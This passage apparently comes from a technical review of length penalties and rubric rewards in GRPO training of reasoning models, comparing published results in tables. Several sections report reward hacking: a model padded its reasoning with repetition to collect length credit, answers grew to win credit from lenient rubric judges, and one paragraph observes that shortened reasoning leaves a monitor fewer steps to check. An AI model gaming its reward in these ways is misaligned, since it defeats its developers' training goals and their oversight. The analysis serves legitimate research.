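The first part is the usual credit for being right, reduced by the length penalty on an average right answer. The second part is the fair comparison with other right answers. At γ = 0.00002 per token, a right answer in this group has an average reward of 0.8 instead of 1. The two advantages, 0.64 and 0.56, are both positive, so training discourages neither answer, but the policy has less incentive to solve problems that need long reasoning.

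The second fault is that the same γ applies to easy and hard problems. On a hard problem the policy finds few correct answers to learn from, and a heavy penalty weakens the signal from those few. A fixed penalty is not wrong in itself, since a policy maximizing R(L) would use tokens on each problem until the return from more tokens fell to the same λ.

Their remedy, dynamic decoupled conditional advantage (DDCA), calculates one advantage for accuracy and another for length. For the length part, it measures how far each right answer lies from the mean length of the right answers, in standard deviations, and converts this to a number between 0 and 1. It then compares that number with the average for the other right answers and multiplies the difference by ρ. Wrong answers get a length advantage of zero. Peng and colleagues tested the method on a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters:

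| Training | Average over four maths benchmarks | GSM8K (grade school) | AIME 2025 (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0%, 6,612 tokens | 81.2%, 1,683 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| No length term | 68.1%, 6,061 tokens | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens |
| GRPO with linear penalty | 64.6%, 4,747 tokens | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens |
| DDCA | 68.5%, 4,908 tokens | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |

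DDCA clearly gives the better trade-off, but the results don't fully fit the explanation that a fixed penalty is too lenient on easy problems. If it were, the linear penalty should have had little effect on GSM8K, but it removed three quarters of the tokens and lowered accuracy by five points. The cancellation of λ explains this better, because easy problems produce the most all-correct groups. DDCA also doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and some of its advantage over the linear penalty may come from that change.

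Peng and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. Without the factor ρ, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell back to 21.9%, a difference of one or two problems out of 30, while accuracy on the easier MATH500 benchmark barely changed. Without the separate comparison among right answers, AIME accuracy was 25.4% and responses were longer, at 11,111 tokens. The longer responses are hard to reconcile with the claim that dilution over-penalizes length.

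### Length terms that average to zero

A developer can also centre the length term, so that it adds nothing to the group's total reward. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, adapted the Kimi k1.5 penalty in this way:

length term = λ × (mean length − L) / (longest − shortest) for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one

The mean, longest and shortest lengths are calculated from the correct answers only. The length terms for these answers cancel out, so only better accuracy can raise the group's total reward. Ning and colleagues hoped this would stop the policy from trading accuracy for brevity, but found that the policy could still do so.

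Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway, so centring the term beforehand doesn't change the update. They prove that when a rollout's reward depends on the rest of its group, GRPO favours whatever raises that rollout's own reward and lowers the rewards of the others. A term whose total across the group is constant cannot change the group's expected reward, yet GRPO amplifies it by K/(K − 1), where K is the group size, which is a factor of 1.14 for eight rollouts. Their proof covers GRPO without the division, and their experiments concern diversity, not length. But many length terms, including those of Kimi k1.5 and Arora and Zanette, compare rollouts within a group, so a developer can't assume that training maximizes the average of the reward as written.

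Ning and colleagues' results show how strong a centred term can be. Their small model reasons in internal vectors instead of words. They applied the length penalty only to all-correct groups, with a λ of 0.0001, and rewarded longer reasoning in mixed groups with a coefficient a thousand times larger. One version of the model still used 53% fewer reasoning tokens after training, with accuracy almost unchanged at 50%. Another used 62% fewer and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. GRPO's division probably explains why such a small penalty had so large an effect.

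*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also compares response length with the average length of correct answers, but only on easy problems, and reports much shorter responses at nearly the same performance. This is partly because the selected checkpoint was the one with the shortest responses among those within one point of the original validation score.

### Normalizing each reward separately

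When a developer adds several rewards together before normalizing, different combinations can produce the same advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, gives the example of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one rollout fails both tests, GRPO gives the other the same advantage, 0.71, whether it passes one test or both. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first, applies the developer's weights and then adds the results. With this method, passing both tests gives an advantage of 1.41. A final normalization over the whole batch keeps the scale steady.

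Liu and colleagues trained models on maths, giving one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. In both runs, the policy learned to meet the limit within about 100 steps and lost accuracy as it did, but GDPO recovered more of that loss. On larger models and easier benchmarks, the two methods were often within a percentage point of each other.

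Normalizing each reward separately does not restore the trade-off set by λ. Multiplying every length reward by ten leaves its normalized value unchanged, so only the weight applied after normalization determines its influence. Rubric scores are rescaled too, so scores that run from 0.79 to 0.81 within a group have as much influence as scores that run from 0 to 1, even when the difference is judge error.

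Adjusting the reward weights gave poor control over response length in these experiments. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, and only cutting the weight to a quarter had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the rewards, arguing that a policy will maximize an easy reward first even if its weight is low.

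They also tested GRPO without the division, the remedy Arora and Zanette chose. On a tool-calling task, the policy matched GDPO's correctness reward in training but never learned the required output format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward. A developer who drops the division therefore has to set the scale of each reward carefully.

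### Charging only right answers

Liu and colleagues got better results when they gave the length point only to correct answers. This condition, often called a gate, raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. The share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, which suggests that the ungated reward had led the model to cut useful reasoning.

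In the earlier hard problem, applying the length penalty only to correct answers makes the attempt worthwhile. The policy loses the 0.20 only in the 15% of cases where it succeeds, so trying earns an average reward of 0.12 and giving up earns nothing. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, adds that a short response may be concise or a guess, and a flat length penalty treats both alike. As training with such a penalty continued, its model gave up reasoning more quickly than it could learn to keep its queries relevant.

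In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that gating the brevity reward, so that only right answers earn it, gave higher accuracy and shorter output than rewarding brevity in all answers. The paper's explanation is that without the gate, short wrong answers earn about as much as long right ones, which weakens the pressure to shorten the right ones.

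Even with gating, a right answer can have a negative advantage. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the Metis-1.6 model, analyses a reward of 1 for right answers up to the median length of the group's right answers, 0.5 for longer right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Once more than two thirds of a group are right, which means at least 11 in a group of 16, every longer right answer has a negative advantage. By the same formula, reducing the deduction to 0.1 raises the threshold to about 95% but doesn't remove it.

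A developer can gate the rubric as well. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, trained models to answer questions by linking facts across long collections of documents. Their rubric lists the people, places and things along the correct chain of reasoning, and the rubric score is the share that the response names, divided by the highest share in its group. The reward is:

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

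Without the gate, a response could earn credit by listing names from the documents. Lin and colleagues compared the two versions on a 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 53.3 on five benchmarks before training. It reached 59.0 with gated credit and 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn rubric credit. The ungated run had the higher combined reward in training because wrong answers added rubric credit to the total, but it scored lower on both parts of the reward. Increasing the rubric's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 in the gated version also lowered the average to 57.1.

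The gate did not stop responses from growing. Around step 120, many rollouts reached the limit of 32,000 tokens before giving an answer and so earned nothing. Length then fell, and later climbed again. Lin and colleagues call this self-regulating and attribute it to the gate and the limit together. The marginal condition also predicts this pattern when λ is zero and the rubric rewards naming more things, because the reward then keeps rising with length until the limit.

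### Rubric scores have no pass mark

Where a task has both an answer check and a rubric, the developer can make the length term depend on the check. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines correctness, a judge's scores for four qualities of the reasoning, and conciseness. When training its conciseness specialist, it rewards brevity only in correct answers. In a comparison run with GDPO, it does not make the conciseness score depend on correctness, on the grounds that the weights should prevent reward hacking. That seems optimistic given Liu and colleagues' finding that weights hardly changed behaviour.

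Many rubric tasks have no such check, and a cut-off at, say, 0.8 would put responses scoring 0.79 and 0.81 in different categories. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* avoids a cut-off by multiplying the reward by a factor that falls as the response gets longer relative to the group's average. The paper shows that an added penalty gives length the same weight in the advantage however good the response is, whereas multiplication weights length by the response's own reward. In its experiments, added penalties led to rapid shortening and severe losses at every strength tested, while multiplication did not.

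Multiplication can still reverse the judge's verdict. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applied this rescaling to stored groups of rollouts. With graded scores, 11.73% of advantages changed sign, so the update would have discouraged a response that quality alone favoured, or the reverse. With the same scores converted to pass or fail, only 0.30% changed sign. Graded scores within a group are often close together, so a small length adjustment is enough to cause a reversal. A reversal is an error if the developer meant brevity only to break ties, but not if λ is meant to trade some quality for brevity, because a slightly better reply that is much longer should then lose.

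Weng and colleagues want quality alone to decide which responses to encourage. Their method calculates advantages from quality, then adds a bonus for responses that are above average in quality and shorter than the other above-average ones. The bonus is larger when those responses have similar scores. On two models, the method kept 98% to 102% of the improvement from training on quality alone, with about 30% fewer tokens, while the two reward-based alternatives kept 68% to 76%. That improvement is an average over three benchmarks, however, and both models scored lower on instruction-following after training than before, with or without length control. Because there is no pass mark, the method uses the group's average instead, so some responses qualify for the bonus even in a group of poor ones.

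*Think When You Need* (2025) instead ties the length deduction to the gaps between scores. A response loses reward for every shorter response that scores at least as well, but the total deduction is always smaller than the gap to the next lower score. If two responses score 0.8 and a third scores 0.6, the longer of the first two drops to about 0.73 and still ranks above the third. A response that outscores all the others loses nothing, even if it is longer and its lead is tiny, so a judge that favours length could still encourage padding.

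### Does each question have one best length?

The marginal condition requires only that extra tokens bring shrinking gains, but some methods assume more. In *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) assume that accuracy on each question is a concave function of length with a single peak. They therefore conclude that a policy should keep its average length close to the peak and vary as little as possible around it.

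A policy would be most accurate if every response had the best length, but real policies' response lengths vary, so the best length to aim for depends on how accuracy falls on either side of the peak. If accuracy drops steeply for shorter responses and slowly for longer ones, the policy should aim somewhat above the peak. Accuracy may also peak at two lengths, for instance when a question has a short solution that uses a trick and a long one that works through the cases. The average length of the correct answers would then fall between the two peaks, where few attempts of either kind succeed.

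The evidence for a single peak is limited. Xia and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question, sorted them by length and measured the accuracy in each length range. They plot one curve for AMC, an easier competition, and one for AIME 2025. In both, accuracy rises and then falls as answers get longer, but each curve combines many questions, so neither shows that accuracy peaks for any single question. The fall could come from hard questions, which tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones.

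Their training method depends less on the assumption than the theory does. It penalizes length on easier questions and rewards it on harder ones, relative to the average length of right answers to questions with the same solve rate. They compared this reference with the average for the question itself, which should be closer to a question's own best length:

| Reference length | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
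|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the same question | 65.74% | 5,591 |
| Right answers to equally difficult questions | 66.79% | 5,494 |
| All right answers in the batch | 66.36% | 6,665 |

Using each question's own average gave the lowest accuracy. That average may be a noisy estimate because it comes from only ten rollouts, but the result does not support the idea that each question has its own optimum.

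*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) assumes only that length can help or hurt accuracy on a given question. It compares the accuracy of shorter and longer responses to each question, then penalizes length if the shorter ones do better, rewards it if the longer ones do, and ignores it if they tie. They would tie if accuracy didn't vary with length, in which case no length would be best. The paper says correctness remains the main term, but the length term can be just as large. On a question where longer responses do better, a wrong answer of the maximum length earns a reward of 1, nearly as much as a very short correct one.

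## Training runs with correctness and length but no judge

A judge scoring against a rubric may reward extra text for its own sake, which complicates experiments on length. Maths and programming tasks avoid this problem because answers can be checked automatically, so they show the effect of a length term more clearly. Most of the controlled experiments train models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems.

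### Accuracy peaks at a middling length

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares many versions of three models, with the versions of each model differing mainly in their length term. The models are a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. All were trained on the DAPO maths problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a limit of 16,000 tokens, and the DeepSeek model was also trained on programming tasks. For maths, the DeepSeek runs used Arora and Zanette's reward at strengths up to α = 1, the adaptive length penalty and DRPO. The other runs used either the adaptive penalty or no length term.

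In most cases, accuracy rose with average response length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version with an adaptive penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version with no length term scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. On this benchmark, training on correctness alone made responses longer than the length at which accuracy peaked. The same pattern appeared on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+, though only the DeepSeek model was tested on them.

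One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which did at least as well without a length term as with the best penalty. Another was AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths benchmarks, where accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. Even the longest responses in those runs may have been shorter than the best length.

In further tests on the DeepSeek model, doubling the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't remove the decline at long lengths, so truncation isn't the main cause. Unequal computing time doesn't explain the results either, because models with strong penalties still did worse when every run had the same computing time, even though this gave them more training steps.

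Length can also change for reasons unrelated to the reward. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, responses shrank and scores fell when the trainer made many small updates from each large batch of rollouts. Using each batch for a single update stopped the decline. The study also tried GFPO, which trains on only the shortest rollouts in each group, but responses grew longer than with no length control. The study suggests that discarding long rollouts also discards long wrong answers, so the policy does not learn to avoid them. Overlong filtering has the same weakness.

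### Why the most common answer keeps improving

The study sampled many answers to each problem and recorded whether the most common one was right. This measure kept rising with length even where the accuracy of individual answers had levelled off or fallen. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| Policy | Problem A | Problem B | Accuracy per sample | Most common answer right |
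|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 90% right | 40% right, 60% the same wrong answer | 65% | On one problem |
| Longer reasoning | 70% right | 45% right, wrong answers all different | 57.5% | On both problems |

Longer reasoning stops the policy from consistently making the same mistake on problem B, but gives it more chances to go wrong on problem A. The study measures the second effect by the share of samples that differ from the most common answer. On Qwen3-4B-Base, that share rose steadily with length. In the other settings that the study examines most closely, it was high for short responses, lowest near the best per-sample accuracy, and high again for long responses. Short responses disagreed because the policy hadn't yet converged on an answer, and long ones because samples drifted away from the most common answer even as it became correct more often.

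The correctness reward scores each rollout separately, so longer reasoning can lower the reward even as it makes a majority vote more accurate. A developer who plans to sample many answers and take the most common one may therefore want reasoning longer than the length that maximises the reward.

### A plain cut-off with a better training recipe

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, an earlier project from the NVIDIA group behind GDPO, tested whether the lost accuracy comes from the length penalty or from the training algorithm. Their only length penalty was a hard limit of 4,000 tokens. Under standard GRPO, a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote shorter responses but steadily lost accuracy on AIME 2024. They made three changes to the algorithm:

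- They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, because cut-offs make group rewards noisier. This raised accuracy by about three points at roughly the same length.
- They raised the cap on how much one update can increase a token's probability. The old cap often blocked words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin new lines of reasoning.
- They discarded prompts whose 16 rollouts all earned the same reward and sampled others. Early in training, nearly half the prompts had no successful rollout, and later about 40% had only successful ones.

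Without the third change, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, even though any correct answer up to 4,000 tokens earned the same reward. With the change, length fell and then rose again towards the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to easy prompts dominating the batch. This explanation seems incomplete, because groups with identical rewards have zero advantage.

The table shows accuracy and average tokens before and after training with the full recipe. The Nemotron run used a limit of 6,000 tokens.

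| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average tokens, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, before | 84.3%, 5,500 | 29.8%, 16,916 | 10,499 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, after | 87.0%, 1,652 | 34.4%, 3,551 | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek 7B, before | 93.6%, 3,999 | 55.4%, 13,241 | 7,747 |
| DeepSeek 7B, after | 94.2%, 1,634 | 55.6%, 3,230 | 2,405 |
| Nemotron 8B, before | 95.4%, 3,069 | 66.4%, 9,899 | 5,996 |
| Nemotron 8B, after | 95.0%, 1,843 | 63.5%, 3,867 | 2,735 |

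Training cut the two DeepSeek models' token use by about 70% or more without reducing accuracy. However, the comparison is with the models before this training, so the gains may come from extra maths training as much as from brevity. The stronger Nemotron model lost almost three points on AIME 2024, which Liu and colleagues attribute to public training problems that were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled to 70%, to the original model, which then scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens.

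They then trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with other length terms: a cosine penalty, L1's maximum version, and Laser, a length reward from an earlier project. None produced both shorter responses and higher accuracy than the rest, and each gave a different balance between the two. Truncation did as well as or better than the more complicated terms. It also reduced the compute needed for training, because it stops each rollout at the length limit. A model trained on Laser's reward with the new recipe outperformed the published Laser models.

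### When a length term wrecks the policy

A length term can be more harmful under standard GRPO. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trains Qwen3-1.7B on maths for 1,200 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and a separate term with weight β adjusts the reward for wrong answers by their length. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per response.

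| β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Four of the five runs ended up giving short, often wrong answers. The second run with β = 0 clearly didn't maximize the combined reward. Even with the full bonus on every right answer, an accuracy of 59.6% earns only 0.77 per response, while the original model earned at least 0.89 without any bonus. The policy kept shortening its reasoning after this had begun to lower its reward.

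The paper concludes that length terms on wrong answers cause collapse, and reports the same pattern across 11 reward designs. The runs in the table are weaker evidence, because one of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed. Accuracy also seems to depend on length in much the same way in every run. At around 2,000 tokens, it was between 82% and 85% whatever the value of β. In the one run the paper calls stable, responses may simply have shortened more slowly, and accuracy fell by more than three points in the last 200 steps.

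The proposed mechanism also has problems. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.9, so dividing by a tiny standard deviation in an all-wrong group does not make the advantage grow without limit, contrary to the paper's argument. Differences of a few tokens can still produce advantages of ordinary size, however. The explanation also assumes a penalty that grows with length, but the printed formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. If the runs used that formula, the wrong-answer term should have encouraged longer responses.

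*To Think or Not to Think* tests a simpler reward, which subtracts L divided by the maximum length from the reward for both right and wrong answers. The outcome varied by model:

- Qwen3-1.7B abruptly collapsed after about 35 steps.
- Qwen3-4B shortened its responses at first, but later its average length rose again. Right answers kept getting shorter, while wrong responses stayed long and more of them had no final answer.
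- Qwen3-8B shortened steadily and stayed accurate on the questions it answered.

These results fit DLER's finding that the choice of length penalty matters less under a better training recipe. DLER uses a batch-wide standard deviation, which prevents small length differences from dominating the update.

### Penalties that change during training

A fixed penalty is hard to set. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) notes that a large one can cause collapse into short, wrong answers, while a small one may barely reduce length. LEASH avoids a fixed value by adjusting the penalty to keep responses near a target length. For a target of T tokens, Li and colleagues use:

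reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise −1) − λ × max(0, L/T − 1), clipped to between −1 and 1

After each update, LEASH raises λ, the weight on its length penalty, if the average length is above the target and lowers it if the average is below. With λ at 0.1 and a target of 4,000 tokens, a right answer of 16,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.7. A wrong answer already has the lowest possible reward, so clipping removes any length penalty on it. LEASH therefore penalizes length only in right answers, although its formula appears to cover wrong ones too.

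Li and colleagues trained two models on 3,939 maths problems, starting with λ at 0.1 for the smaller and 0.2 for the larger. The results are averages over four maths competitions:

| Model | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

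The small model used 62.7% fewer tokens and gained 0.8 points. The stronger model lost more than five points with a smaller reduction in tokens, which suggests that less of its reasoning was waste. The 0.8-point gain is small compared with the variation between evaluations. Li and colleagues measured the published Laser model at 32.8% on AIME 2024, while the DLER team measured the same model at 30.6%.

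Keeping λ fixed at 0.1 gave the small model 31.5% with 6,635 tokens, so adjusting λ probably helped there. Adjusting it made almost no difference for the larger model with a target of 8,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, LEASH brought the small DeepSeek model to 30.4% with 6,779 tokens, while DLER's plain cut-off brought the same model to 34.4% with 3,551. The training problems differed, but this comparison also suggests that the training recipe matters more than the penalty.

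By the end of training, the small model's rollouts averaged about 2,000 tokens, half the target, and λ had fallen almost to zero. Neither the penalty nor the correctness reward directly favoured responses that short. DLER's run without resampling settled at a similar length with the same threshold. This may be partly because response lengths vary, so a policy has to average well below the threshold to keep its longer responses under it.

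A developer can also wait until the policy has learned the task before penalising length. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "lazy" penalty that applies only when the answer is right, training accuracy is improving steadily, and the response exceeds the shortest right answer by more than a set margin. On logic problems, it cut response length by 40% and raised performance by 14 points. On maths problems, it cut length by 33% with no loss in performance. The length figures are averages over all training steps, so they measure savings during training rather than the length of the finished model's responses.

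Another option is to penalize length on only some prompts. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) does this for a set share of the groups in each batch, and reports that reasoning became 47.3% shorter and accuracy rose 1.48%. Accuracy was hard to maintain when the share was too large. Very easy training problems also made reasoning length collapse quickly, probably because they produce many all-correct groups.

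### Paying for length where it seems to help

*To Think or Not to Think*, published in September 2026, gives the length term a different sign on different questions:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + d × L / maximum length

Here d is −1 if the shorter eight of 16 rollouts are more accurate, +1 if the longer eight are, and 0 if they tie. The models trained on the MATH dataset with a limit of 6,144 tokens. The table gives average accuracy and tokens over four maths benchmarks:

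| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Adaptive length penalty | Direction-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 | 41.2%, 9,049 | 42.3%, 9,862 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,371 | 58.8%, 8,292 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

The new reward gave the highest accuracy and the fewest tokens at every model size. But correctness-only training alone cut Qwen3-4B's responses by 30%, probably in part because of the 6,144-token limit. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, the new reward's accuracy lead over correctness-only training fell from 2.6 points to 0.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 1.0 to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B. These seeds varied only the evaluation, so they don't show how much results would differ between training runs.

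The length term was also inactive on most questions. The researchers recomputed d from random subsets of four rollouts. For Qwen3-4B, the result matched the full group's d on 90.7% of all questions, but on only 50.9% of those where the full group's d was nonzero. These figures imply that d was nonzero on at most 19% of questions. The direction was also noisy, since even subsets of eight rollouts reproduced a nonzero d only 74% of the time.

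The idea behind the method is that length matters most on questions the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the right answers. However, the analysis measures each response's distance from that average, so right answers cluster around zero by construction. If wrong answers vary more in length, the graph will show a peak even if length has no effect on accuracy.

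### Repeating text to collect length credit

The cosine reward is an earlier attempt to encourage longer thinking on hard problems. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, first trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a reward only for right answers. Both models' reasoning grew until it hit the context limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. The researchers then made the reward change smoothly with length, from r₀ at zero tokens to r₁ at the maximum:

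reward = r₁ + ½(r₀ − r₁)(1 + cos(πL / maximum length))

The reward for a right answer fell from 2 at zero length (r₀) to 1 at the length limit (r₁). The reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0 over the same range, so the shortest wrong answers received the largest penalty. Halfway to the limit, a right answer earned 1.5 and a wrong one −5. A response cut off at the limit scored −10.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this reward made length and training accuracy more stable and improved test results. With more training, however, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of trying another approach, became less frequent.

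The formula explains why repetition paid. Write s for ½(1 + cos(πL / maximum length)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the response grows. If the chance of a right answer is p whatever the length, the expected reward is:

p(1 + s) − 10(1 − p)s = p + (11p − 10)s

When p is below 10/11, or about 91%, a smaller s gives a higher reward. On any problem that the model solves less often than that, the length term makes padding the response with useless text increase the expected reward, as long as the response finishes before the limit.

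Yeo and colleagues added a penalty of 0.05 for each token in a repeated 40-token sequence. Reasoning became shorter and test performance improved. The penalty worked best when it applied mainly to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 55.7% to 58.0%. However, a penalty on exact repetition can't detect padding that uses new wording.

Two other papers found similar behaviour. *To Think or Not to Think* also tried a reward that always favoured longer responses. Responses grew almost to the length limit and contained more repetitive checking, and the share with a final answer fell to around 35% for Qwen3-1.7B and 40% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy among answered questions barely changed. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models exploit rewards designed to encourage longer responses.

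### What disappears when reasoning shortens

Liu and colleagues counted the steps in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning on AIME 2024, treating each blank line as a break. The average fell from 461 steps to 118, and the number of words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" fell from 207 to 51. Most of the reduction came from wrong responses, which fell from 736 steps to 131, while correct ones fell from 245 to 108.

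Li and colleagues tracked three groups of words as LEASH shortened the small DeepSeek model's responses on two years of AIME problems:

| Measure, per response | Before | After | Per 1,000 tokens, before | Per 1,000 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 16,900 | 6,200 | | |
| Concluding words ("So", "Therefore") | 63.5 | 26.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Rechecking words ("recheck", "reconsider") | 9.4 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
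| Planning words ("First", "Step") | 30.5 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

After training with LEASH, responses contained fewer rechecking words only because they were shorter, and planning words were the only group that declined faster than length. The rates per thousand tokens therefore don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that LEASH removes redundant self-checking and keeps the essential structure.

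These word counts don't measure whether a person or a monitoring model can still follow the reasoning. Shorter reasoning leaves less to read, and cutting hundreds of steps from a failed attempt probably makes it clearer. But Li and colleagues suggest that the model replaced explicit planning with more implicit reasoning. If so, readers have fewer cues to follow, and a monitor can't check steps that the model no longer writes down. A direct test would be to have readers find an error or predict the answer from each version of the reasoning.

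### What changes when a judge scores the response

In maths, the reply is often little more than a boxed number, so these token counts are mostly thinking. They can't show whether a length term makes a medical or legal answer too brief, or whether a model would shorten its thinking to make room for a longer reply.

An answer checker also gives no credit for extra text, so padding increased the reward in these experiments only when the length term favored it. A rubric with many presence criteria can reward padding directly, which would make the direction-conditioned reward risky. If the judge gave longer replies higher scores, the longer half of each group would come out ahead, d would be +1, and the policy would be rewarded twice for the same padding.

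With graded scores, LEASH and the lazy penalty would need a pass mark, and DLER's resampling would probably discard fewer groups because exact ties would be less likely. Two essays can't be the same answer the way two numbers can, so researchers can't easily tell whether longer reasoning improves the typical essay or only makes essays more varied.

In the runs that collapsed, accuracy measured by the answer checker fell by more than 20 points, so the damage was obvious. A lenient judge could hide a similar decline by crediting short replies for criteria they hadn't met.

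## Do answers grow when a rubric is the reward?

In theory, a rubric that mostly checks whether an answer includes certain things should lengthen answers when nothing penalizes length. Several teams have trained models on a judge's score without a length term, and answers grew in most runs. But answers became much shorter in one project, and in another, a reward for avoiding unsupported statements shortened them within a few training steps.

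### Growth in medical and science answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record of answer growth. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. The model writes no separate thinking tokens, so all the growth was in the reply. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, and GRPO compared 16 rollouts per prompt, each up to 2,000 tokens.

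Mahmoud and colleagues trained once in each domain with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers but took no part in training. The weak judge agreed with their majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% in both domains. Average answer length grew in all four runs:

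| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

In the medical run with the strong judge, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The same model's answers to HealthBench questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, although it had not trained on that benchmark, so the model had learned to write more in general. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effects on HealthBench are consistent with its more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain why length grew less, because they were never part of the reward.

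The weak judge probably encouraged growth by accepting text that was merely on topic. In its medical run, the share of newly granted credit that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, but answers still nearly tripled in length, so judging errors can't fully explain the growth.

The token limit may also have hidden some growth. Medical answers in the weak-judge run averaged roughly 8,600 characters, or close to 2,000 tokens of English text.

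### Which criteria rose with length

Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 medical criteria by what the judge had to check. They then tracked 500 prompts over eight checkpoints of the strong-judge run and correlated answer length with the share of criteria met:

| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before and after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1%, 33.7% | +0.37 |
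| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0%, 46.1% | +0.32 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2%, 59.9% | +0.11 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6%, 60.4% | +0.42 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0%, 58.4% | +0.30 |
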